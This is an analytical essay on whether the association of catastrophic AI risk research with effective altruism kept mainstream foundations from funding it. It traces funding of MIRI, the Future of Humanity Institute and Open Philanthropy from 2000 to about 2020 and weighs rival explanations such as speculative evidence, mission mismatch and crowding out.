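# Did the link with effective altruism keep mainstream funders away from catastrophic AI risk research?

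## The claim, its rivals and how to tell them apart

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A small field of researchers and policy specialists tries to reduce it. Most of their charitable funding has come from a few donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour. Conventional foundations, such as those that have funded work on public health or nuclear weapons for decades, gave the subject very little for a long time.

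One explanation, the deterrence claim, is that mainstream funders avoided catastrophic AI risk research because they identified it with effective altruism and with the circle of internet intellectuals who worried about AI before effective altruism had a name. If the claim is true, the movement that did most to build the field also narrowed the range of people willing to fund it. But several more ordinary explanations fit the same facts, and the main difficulty is telling them apart.

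### The people and the money

Concern about catastrophic AI risk predates effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, originally to speed up the building of human-level AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its change of direction to 2005, after the staff had realised that a superintelligence might do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and the site LessWrong. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, the first large academic centre to take up the question. Campos and Schiff trace both institutes to transhumanism, which takes a favourable view of a "post-human" future. Those roots could have put off a cautious foundation even without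 any link to effective altruism.

Effective altruism took its name in 2011, also at Oxford. The philosopher William MacAskill's 2019 definition, quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), includes working out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources". This doesn't single out AI. The movement is linked to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Extinction would remove that whole future, so on this view even a small chance of it matters a great deal.

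Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest grantmaker on catastrophic AI risk. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity among the grantmaker's other causes, so a foundation could admire Open Philanthropy and still want no involvement in its work on AI.

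A mainstream funder is a foundation or public agency whose priorities and staff do not come from effective altruism. Ford, MacArthur and the national science agencies are clear examples. Some donors are neither mainstream nor effective altruist funders. Elon Musk, for example, gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, but he is an individual donor, not a conventional foundation.

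Any count of mainstream funding also depends on what counts as AI safety. On the simplest account, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. That would include work on biased hiring software and on police use of face recognition, most of which goes under the name of AI ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes this account and argues that it doesn't fit how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. AI governance, meaning research and policy work on the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how AI is built and used, overlaps with both safety and ethics. A foundation can therefore spend heavily on "AI", or even on "safe AI", and give nothing to the study of catastrophe.

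### Four steps

The deterrence claim sounds like a single assertion. It is really a chain:

1. The cause becomes identified with effective altruism, so that people who hear about AI catastrophe think of the movement.
2. The people who decide on grants at mainstream funders notice.
3. This changes their decisions. They turn down, or never consider, work that they would have paid for had it come without the link.
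4. Because they stay out, the money stays concentrated among donors close to the movement, and the cause looks more than ever like the movement's own.

Step one is easy to document. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the trajectory of AI safety as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, goes further, calling the ideas of effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk "foundational" to the field. That association may not last, though. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, reports that people who once thought of themselves as effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

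There is decent indirect evidence for step two. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group that studies automated decisions, discusses catastrophic AI scenarios and names longtermism and effective altruism as the schools of thought at issue. If campaigners draw the connection, foundation officers who handle technology very probably do too. AlgorithmWatch is not a funder, however, so this shows only that outsiders can see the link.

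The third step requires showing that the same proposal, from equally able people with no link to the movement, would have been funded. Evidence for the first two steps can't show this. A funder can know about the link and fund the work anyway. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists, in its chronology of the field, an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, a public body, to Bostrom, and few people were closer to the cause than he was. A funder can also know about the link, dislike it, and decline for a separate reason that would have been enough on its own.

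Causation could also run the other way. Suppose mainstream funders ignored catastrophic AI risk from the start because it seemed to them like science fiction. The only people left to fund the research would have been those with an unusual taste for neglected and speculative causes, such as effective altruists. The field would then have become identified with effective altruism because nobody else was funding it. An observer in 2020 would have seen a strong association with effective altruism and very little mainstream money, just as if the association had deterred funders, even though it had deterred nobody.

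### Two kinds of reluctance

Step three comes in two versions, which call for different evidence.

One possible mechanism is that the funder fears for its reputation. The officer may think the research sound but expect trouble from a journalist, a trustee or an existing grantee. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises an interview in which Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, describes this fear in effective altruism's own main funder. He claims that Moskovitz grew more concerned about his reputation from about mid-2023 or early 2024, and that projects then had to be obviously low in reputational risk, where being low in risk had once been enough. This is Habryka's account of someone else's motives. Even if he is right, the account concerns a donor at the centre of the movement, so it makes the mechanism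 more plausible but is not evidence about Ford or MacArthur.

In the other version, the funder stays away because it thinks the work carries one side's ideology and does not want to back that side, not because it particularly fears embarrassment. Campos and Schiff describe a real dispute, in which people on the AI ethics side called the safety concerns overblown, even pseudoscientific, and a distraction from harms already happening, while some on the safety side thought catastrophe dwarfed those harms in importance. A foundation whose grantees were on the ethics side would have been funding their opponents if it had supported safety research. AlgorithmWatch's position gives an idea of what a mild form of this reluctance looks like. The organization takes long-term risks seriously, but it rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus and finds gaps in both longtermism and effective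 altruism when they are applied to AI's social and political effects.

The two motives should lead funders to behave differently. A funder that fears for its reputation should start funding the work once a respectable university or government body vouches for it, and stop after a scandal. A funder with an ideological objection will not care much about either, but may pay for very similar research if somebody frames it as accountability or public safety.

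### The rivals

Four other explanations compete with the deterrence claim.

The evidence was speculative, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and estimates of its likelihood rest on argument. The podcast episode *David Thorstad, Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk* raises similar doubts about longtermist estimates of existential risk in general. Campos and Schiff add that grantmakers lack clear measures of success, whereas environmental funders can measure carbon emissions or water quality.

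Catastrophic AI risk did not match foundations' missions. A foundation with programmes on housing, democracy and the arts has none that covers human extinction, and a programme officer cannot easily start one.

A rival explanation is that foundations lacked the expertise. In *Diversify funding for AI Safety*, a proposal on the fundraising site Manifund, Angie Normandale describes meetings in August 2024 with grant consultants from the United States, Britain and Australia about money for PIBBSS, a small research organisation. She writes that the consultants knew fundraising well but "struggled to comprehend our niche and value add".

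A rival explanation is that mainstream funders may have stayed away because someone else was already paying. Economists call it crowding out when a donor gives less to a cause because another donor has it covered, and donors may easily assume this when one funder dominates a field. Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder here, says the incentive now runs the other way. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. That is a pitch to prospective donors, and it describes 2025. A foundation officer glancing at the field in 2018 had no reason to know about any such arrangement.

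More than one of these explanations can be true, and some of them overlap with the deterrence claim. For example, an officer who calls the evidence speculative may be repeating what a colleague said about effective altruists.

### What each explanation predicts

A fact supports an explanation only to the extent that the explanation makes the fact more likely than its rivals do. All the explanations predict that mainstream funding would be scarce, at least after 2015, so the scarcity alone is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Telling them apart requires facts on which their predictions differ.

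| Explanation | Before effective altruism existed | Other catastrophic risks | After the 2022 scandal | Funders' stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: reputation | No special reluctance, except toward the rationalists | Mainstream money where the movement is absent, less where it is prominent | Funders retreat, or enter only through institutions with no visible link | Controversy, or a polite substitute for it |
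| Deterrence: ideology | As above | The same risk gets money under a different framing | Little change from the scandal itself | One-sidedness; preference for present harms |
| Speculative evidence | Very little money | Money follows the historical record: more for nuclear war and pandemics | Money rises as AI systems improve, scandal or no scandal | Unproven risk; no way to measure success |
| Mission mismatch | Very little money | Money only where an existing programme covers the risk | New AI money goes to jobs, rights and democracy | "Outside our priorities" |
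| Lack of expertise | Very little money | Money where staff already know the field | Slow growth as foundations hire specialists | Inability to judge proposals |
| Crowding out | More mainstream interest than later, since no large donor is present | Mainstream giving falls wherever one donor dominates | Mainstream giving rises as a large donor disappears | Others have it covered |

The scandal in the fourth column is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes, including AI safety, through a grantmaking body called the Future Fund. The collapse damaged the movement's reputation and removed one of its biggest donors, so deterrence and crowding out predict opposite responses from mainstream funders. That should make it a good test, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same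 month, and public interest in AI rose for reasons unrelated to either explanation. If mainstream giving rose afterwards, deterrence may still have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

The years before 2011 are a cleaner test, because effective altruism cannot have deterred anybody before it existed. The test is still imperfect, because the rationalists and transhumanists were already there, and a defender of the deterrence claim can say that they deterred funders. But the more of the early reluctance one attributes to them, the less effective altruism needs to have added to it.

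### Which evidence to trust

Evidence on step three varies a good deal in quality. From strongest to weakest:

1. A funder's own account of why it declined. Only the people in the room know what moved them. Minutes, internal memos and the recollections of former staff are worth more than a public statement, which somebody has usually smoothed. No foundation seems to have said publicly that it turned down work on catastrophic AI risk because of effective altruism.
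2. A rejected applicant's account. Applicants know what the funder told them but seldom what it discussed, and "they were afraid of our friends" is a more comfortable conclusion than "they thought our proposal was weak". Normandale's account is a step further removed, since she was dealing with consultants and not with foundations.
3. Timing. If giving falls soon after the link becomes notorious, the claim gains, unless (as in November 2022) something else happened at once.
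4. Comparison with other causes. Coefficient Giving puts philanthropic spending on climate at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. The gap is striking and nearly useless for this purpose, because climate differs from AI in its evidence, its metrics, its age and its supply of experts as well as in its friends. Nuclear and pandemic risk make closer comparisons.
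5. Commentators' opinion. There is plenty of it, and it mostly goes to steps one and two.

The order is only a default. For example, a form letter from a foundation is weaker evidence than a sharp, well-timed change in what it funds.

### Why refusals leave so little behind

American private foundations must list their grants in their annual tax returns, but not the proposals they reject. They also never formally reject most of the work they don't fund. Many accept proposals only by invitation, and a program officer who expects the board to dislike a topic leaves it off the agenda without any record of the omission. Applicants hold back too. A group won't spend weeks on an application to Ford if it expects a no, or if it can get money faster from a donor who already understands the work. When groups don't apply because they have a faster source of money, the grant data look as if mainstream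 funders were deterred, even though those funders made no decision.

Even written refusals are seldom informative. "It does not fit our current priorities" is true of nearly every rejected proposal and offends nobody. An officer worried about the association with effective altruism has every incentive to use that phrase, since the real reason would be awkward to defend and could leak. The lack of public admissions is therefore only weak evidence against the deterrence claim, because there would be few even if the claim were true. Public agencies are somewhat easier to study because some of them, including the US National Science Foundation, send unsuccessful applicants the reviewers' comments, which an applicant who suspects prejudice could publish.

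## Before 2015: little money, and little effective altruism to blame

The Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did most of the early work on AI catastrophe, so who funded them is the first thing to check in asking whether mainstream funders were already staying away before effective altruism.

### The Singularity Institute's donors

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky set up with Brian and Sabine Atkins, began taking donations in April 2001, after getting tax-exempt status. The sums stayed tiny for years. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's reading of the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009, gives a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. The institute's grants in those years went to Yudkowsky for his own research.

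The institute's finances improved when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, took an interest. In the winter of 2005–06 he led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, which together made up most of the institute's donations that year. *SIAI* conceded that its expectation of a broad base of small donors had been badly wrong.

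MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in total. The list covers everyone who gave $5,000 or more and wanted recognition. It includes the Maurice Amado Foundation ($106,000) and the Casey & Family Foundation ($60,000), but not Ford, MacArthur or any national science agency. Large foundations that declined recognition would still have to disclose their grants.

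It isn't clear that the institute asked such funders for much. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), thirteen years after the institute was founded, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed "trying out grant writing to see if that works" among current tasks. This suggests that the institute had probably not received many rejections, so the lack of mainstream money may partly reflect how rarely it applied.

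### Oxford's early money

The Future of Humanity Institute had a much larger donor from the start. Bostrom heard that the philanthropist James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that a small portion paid for Bostrom's institute. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The School's pages give different end dates for its support. *The Future of Humanity Institute* says direct funding ended in 2012, while the 2018 announcement *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* says it continued until 2015.

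Even with Martin's help, the institute was small. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls three salaried researchers besides the director, all under pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. The first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The researchers delivered what the grant required and used the freedom it gave them to think about questions they cared about more. Someone at the institute complained at the time that chasing academic grants forced them into less relevant work, which private donors might then hold against them.

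Sandberg says research money was hard to get because academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline, and the institute had none of these when it began. His explanation doesn't depend on anyone disliking the people associated with the institute.

AI was also not yet the institute's main subject. Its members had discussed AI risk for years, but it became a core part of their research only around 2010, after Bostrom's chapter on AI for a book about existential risk outgrew the book. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. So for about its first five years, the institute hardly had a programme on AI catastrophe that a foundation could have rejected.

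### What AI researchers thought in 2009

Before 2015, a foundation officer who wanted an expert opinion would probably have turned to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009, and the panel's two chairs published an interim report that August.

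Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves), a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that studied these worries suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems.

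The panel's members did agree, however, that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, and some wanted work to define an intelligence explosion properly. A funder could have used those recommendations to build a respectable programme much like later AI safety research, but nothing in the report would have made it seem urgent.

This is good evidence that funders stayed away because the case was speculative. But the chairs discussed fears about loss of control in the same passage as popular novels, films and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, so it is hard to separate the experts' doubts about the idea from their doubts about the people who held it. Bart Selman, one of the two chairs, recalled in a talk five years later, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck people as too alarmist. By the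 time of the talk, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

### A name, and a slow merger

Effective altruism had no name when the panel met. MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people voted in early December 2011 on a name for a new umbrella charity and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". In February 2013, the blogger Jeff Kaufman tracked the competing labels for the community in *A Name for a Movement?* and noted that it seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

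Effective altruism is somewhat older than its name. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that became central to the movement, was already operating, and Yudkowsky had written about how to be "an effective altruist" in 2007. But the new movement focused mostly on global poverty, and it merged with the rationalists gradually. Campos and Schiff describe transhumanists becoming rationalists in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and effective altruism increasingly influencing them from the early 2010s. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI developed closer ties to the movement under Muehlhauser, who ran it from 2011 to 2015. A foundation officer in 2012 who had heard of both AI risk and effective altruism would therefore have had little reason to see them as one thing.

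### Karnofsky's review

The most careful assessment of the Singularity Institute from this period came from inside the emerging effective altruism movement. In 2010, Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks, that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, and that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010). In May 2012 he explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

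The institute wanted to work out a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit what humans want, before anyone built a machine vastly more intelligent than people. Karnofsky objected first that such a machine would be extraordinarily dangerous even if the theory looked airtight. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the machine on after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

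Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that advanced AI would too, and he thought a very capable tool could help people solve the safety problem. In his view, the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by encouraging work on Friendly agents.

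He also thought the scenario required too many specific things to be true at once, especially a sudden jump to general intelligence. Before general intelligence arrived, less general machines might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

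His complaints about the organisation itself were harsher:

- Its arguments were weak, and it had published no clear answer to his main objections.
- It lacked impressive endorsements. Karnofsky's impression was that even Thiel and Kurzweil, its best-known supporters, disagreed with its specific views.
- It had passed up chances to test itself against objective standards.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people.
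- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or safety theory, such as blogging and rationality training. (Karnofsky (2011), his notes from an interview at the institute, has its president planning an expert panel on topics like diet and nutrition.)
- It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, a year in which its budget was $541,080.

Some donors told him that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a gift. He rejected that reasoning and suggested that people who cared about extinction put their money in a fund reserved for the cause until a better option appeared.

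Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky disputed the second objection in the comments under the review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, arguing that the mathematics for a safe tool would not be much easier to get right than for a safe agent. He also wrote that the institute had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks, which again suggests that it had felt little need to court conventional foundations.

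Karnofsky's review is useful here because he had nothing against the people around the institute. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing, called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and later led the field's largest funder. He also wasn't put off simply because the subject was speculative. He listed the usual doubts, such as whether advanced AI was anywhere near or would really be so powerful, and wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only problems. An officer at MacArthur who looked as closely would have had ample grounds to decline without worrying about anyone's reputation. The review explains why a serious funder would have turned the institute down, but not why nobody paid for a better group to do the work.

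### Friction over something else

Established philanthropy did clash with effective altruism before 2015, but not over AI risk. In *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger and Penna (2013) called the movement "defective altruism" and accused it of "charitable imperialism". Berger was president and chief executive of Charity Navigator, a large American charity rater.

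Berger and Penna were angry that effective altruists ranked causes against each other. The philosopher Peter Singer had asked in a talk whether it was better to give one blind American a guide dog or to cure 2,000 people of blindness in poor countries, and had called the choice clear. GiveWell had recommended against helping the victims of the Japanese tsunami. Berger and Penna asked what would happen to the arts, local charities and needy people at home if everyone gave this way. They also expected a small group of experts to end up deciding where everybody's money went. MacAskill replied in the same journal, in *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism*, that people can and must try to work out which charities do the most good.

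The article is weak evidence about foundations, because Charity Navigator rated charities rather than making grants and was to some extent GiveWell's competitor. Still, plenty of foundation staff work on causes that effective altruists rank low, and some of them probably shared the irritation. That could have made them less receptive to anything the movement later championed. But as late as 2013, two prominent critics could attack effective altruism at length without mentioning AI, which later became its most controversial cause. Their article describes GiveWell as fixated on global health and nutrition.

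### Could older associations have done the same work?

Mainstream funding was already missing in 2001, so effective altruism did not cause the original shortage. Crowding out is also a weak explanation for this period. Thiel's gifts of a few hundred thousand dollars a year mattered a great deal to the Singularity Institute, but they are unlikely to have convinced a national foundation that the problem was taken care of.

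That leaves the transhumanists and rationalists, whose reputation effective altruism may later have inherited. Their links to AI risk research were easy to see. The Singularity Institute sponsored the transhumanist conference TransVision in 2004 and 2005, gave a presentation at a life extension conference, and ran an annual Singularity Summit. Some testimony also suggests that the subject carried a stigma. In 2010 Karnofsky noticed people laughing it off. *SIAI*, written in 2011 by a supporter who had signed up with the cryonics organisation Alcor, described experts who wanted to help but were "afraid of social condemnation", and expressed the hope that good press for the summits would embolden them.

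All of that concerns researchers and the general public. No foundation or agency seems to have said in these years that it declined to fund the work because of transhumanism or the rationalists. In the best-documented case of public funding, the EU paid Bostrom's institute to study human enhancement, a topic very close to transhumanism. Oxford's name must have helped, and so must the Uehiro Centre, an established ethics centre that shared the work. Even so, the association did not stop a large public funder from supporting these people once their project fitted a recognised field, applied ethics.

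Around the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If the old name had been the main obstacle to funding, a conventional foundation might have started giving over the next two years, but MIRI's list of contributors shows no sign of one. This is weak evidence, because two years is a short time, the staff were largely the same, and MIRI was only beginning to write grant applications. It was also growing closer to effective altruism during this period.

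## 2015 to 2021: one foundation becomes the main funder

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million. Open Philanthropy, then a project within GiveWell, had paused its own investigation to wait for the outcome of the conference. It named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, and within a few years it was the field's main grantmaker.

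### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

No other funder has explained its reasoning about AI risk in as much detail. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which explains why he held back for years and why he stopped holding back. He first met the arguments in 2007 and found them fascinating, but he felt unqualified to judge them, so he relied on a rule of thumb that an important subject ought to have experts. If the experts didn't endorse MIRI, he reasoned, they probably had good counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish. Many people he talked to found the ideas "wacky", which he took as another sign that something was wrong with the ideas.

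The rule of thumb began to fail when Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no counterarguments and either weren't interested or avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak, and nobody used the distinction between tools and agents that he had relied on in 2012. He concluded that the missing experts did not exist, because no academic field was responsible for studying the question.

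An officer at a conventional foundation would probably have started from the same sensible rule of thumb, but few would have had Karnofsky's opportunities to learn that it was misleading in this case. He had known these people for years, had friends in machine learning, and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky calls his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. Without such connections, it was natural for a funder to wait for the experts, even if it had no worries about anyone's reputation.

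But Karnofsky had distrusted the argument partly because he distrusted the community that brought it to him, which seemed to him to have accomplished little and to be difficult to work with. A funder who treats an idea's supporters as evidence about the idea can be put off by them without embarrassment or ideology playing any part. Karnofsky asked himself whether he had merely been avoiding "low-status people", and wrote that it didn't feel that way but that he had no good way to check. Later, as the same community turned towards effective altruism, he came to see it as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group, and became more inclined to trust its arguments.

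### Who else was paying

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short investigation published in August 2015, listed only one other funder, Musk. MIRI had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had spent about $1 million in 2013. Yet when the Future of Life Institute offered researchers grants from Musk's money, it received some 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. It planned to give out about $6 million in that round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

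Those figures make crowding out unlikely in 2015, since tens of millions of dollars' worth of proposals were set to go unfunded, even if many of them were poor. Lack of expertise also explains less than usual here, because a panel of experts picked the winners and a foundation could have added money without judging any proposals itself. Open Philanthropy did this, and would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had been choosing the winners. However, the round took only about half a year from announcement to awards. Large foundations rarely enter a new subject that fast, so they may have been absent only because they were slow.

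Karnofsky made the full case in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using three criteria: how much is at stake, how neglected the problem is, and whether money can help. On the first, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought it could cause a global catastrophe through misuse, or through an accident in which a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He guessed that the accident risk was not high overall, but that it might still matter a great deal because the stakes were so large.

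He knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had co-founded. Government funders were interested but seemed to work under "heavy constraints", which he didn't specify. Other individual donors gave less or cared about different parts of the problem. He also noted that most of the organisations working on the risk were connected to effective altruism and that their staff overlapped little with mainstream AI researchers. He did not suggest that this connection had kept other funders out. He thought mainstream researchers were absent because their field gave them little incentive to take part.

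Karnofsky did have a worry similar to the deterrence claim, but about AI researchers rather than foundations. He thought alarming publicity could provoke premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation might then turn hostile to any talk of risk. Promoting research that leading scientists had not endorsed could also make people take the whole subject less seriously. Open Philanthropy therefore asked to speak with 35 researchers outside its circle, especially critics, and spoke with 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, although some prominent suspected sceptics declined to talk. Karnofsky still listed the risk that his views came from an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists.

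He expected staff time to be a tighter limit than money. There were few grants anyone could make quickly, and most of the year's work would be talking to people and finding out which technical problems mattered. A foundation with $5 million to spare but nobody to spend a year on the subject would have struggled to use the money well, and I see no reason to think effective altruism's reputation caused that difficulty.

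### How the grants grew

The biggest early grant was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit. The grant was about three times the size of Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument within the field about the grant. Critics held that it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology that the field feared. Defenders replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly later or from others, and that the grant might have given the funder some influence over how seriously OpenAI took safety.

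Forbes India reports that Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, another AI company, in its $124 million funding round in 2021, and that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. A foundation that distrusted technology companies could therefore have objected to AI safety because of its ties to them. Campos and Schiff compare the closeness between people who build AI and people who try to prevent its harms to a friendship between oil executives and environmentalists. They think this closeness may discourage the field from funding work that the industry would find hostile.

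By their count, Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk had reached $330 million by 2023. The money paid for academic research, fellowships, conferences, independent researchers and new organisations, as well as for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The pair find it "difficult to overstate" how much this funding mattered, since it let a single grantmaker express its strategic preferences across the field.

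In late 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, described the AI governance part of the foundation's portfolio. His *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants at least partly about governance: one in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. The number of grants is a poor guide to the money, because one of the two in 2019 was far larger than most of the others.

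Many of the recipients had no particular connection to effective altruism. They included Yale, MIT, Stanford, the RAND Corporation, the World Economic Forum, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several Washington think tanks. Conventional foundations already supported institutions like these for other purposes. A funder that found the research interesting but did not want to be associated with effective altruists could have funded work on catastrophic AI risk at one of these institutions and listed only that respected institution in its annual report.

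Muehlhauser thought it understandable that few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus, because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most actors' planning horizons, and might be impossible to forecast or act on yet. Each reason applies at least as well to foundations. He doesn't mention effective altruism's reputation, which he may not have been well placed to notice after years at the centre of the movement.

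He adds that often nobody can tell whether reaching a goal would make things better or worse, a difficulty he calls sign uncertainty. Strict regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In his example, $1 million has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, so the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 each, even though success is still twice as likely as harm. Open Philanthropy often dropped such goals, and a foundation less willing to take risks had even more reason to avoid them.

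### How the cause took on an identity

In 2016, an outsider might well have thought of AI risk as a hobby of the technology industry. That September, a philanthropy commentary titled *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* covered Open Philanthropy's grant for a new research centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. The connection with effective altruism became much more visible over the following years, and Open Philanthropy's funding was a major reason.

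Staff moved between a few organisations. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on science before he led safety research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky thought such connections helped a funder avoid mistakes in a subject where mistakes were easy to make, but the connections could also make the field look closed to outsiders.

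Open Philanthropy also decided to fund the growth of the effective altruism community, and put Beckstead in charge of those grants. Karnofsky argued that supporting people who share one's goals is among the best things a philanthropist can do. In 2018, 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists and steered many of them towards AI. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), the transcript of Dewey's public account of the AI programme, appeared on the effective altruism movement's website.

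Even the route a payment took could show the link with effective altruism. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a research group at the Future of Humanity Institute. In May 2020 it received $450,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy notes that a later grant to GovAI, $2,537,600 to build up AI governance research, went through the Centre for Effective Altruism. A programme officer doing a routine check on GovAI's finances would have found the movement's name on the paperwork, though the reason for this route may have been purely administrative.

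The donors themselves were less attached to the name. Tuna told Forbes India that she would rather "emphasise the ideas over the label".

Campos and Schiff say the culture that grew up around this money values uncomfortable truths, sets high standards for argument and prefers calculation to intuition. They quote a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture" and hold the rationalists partly responsible. They also say that influence moved in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI to effective altruists such as Karnofsky, Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano. The newcomers were more hopeful about making AI safe and expected its abilities to grow gradually, so they preferred to experiment on existing systems and work closely with the industry.

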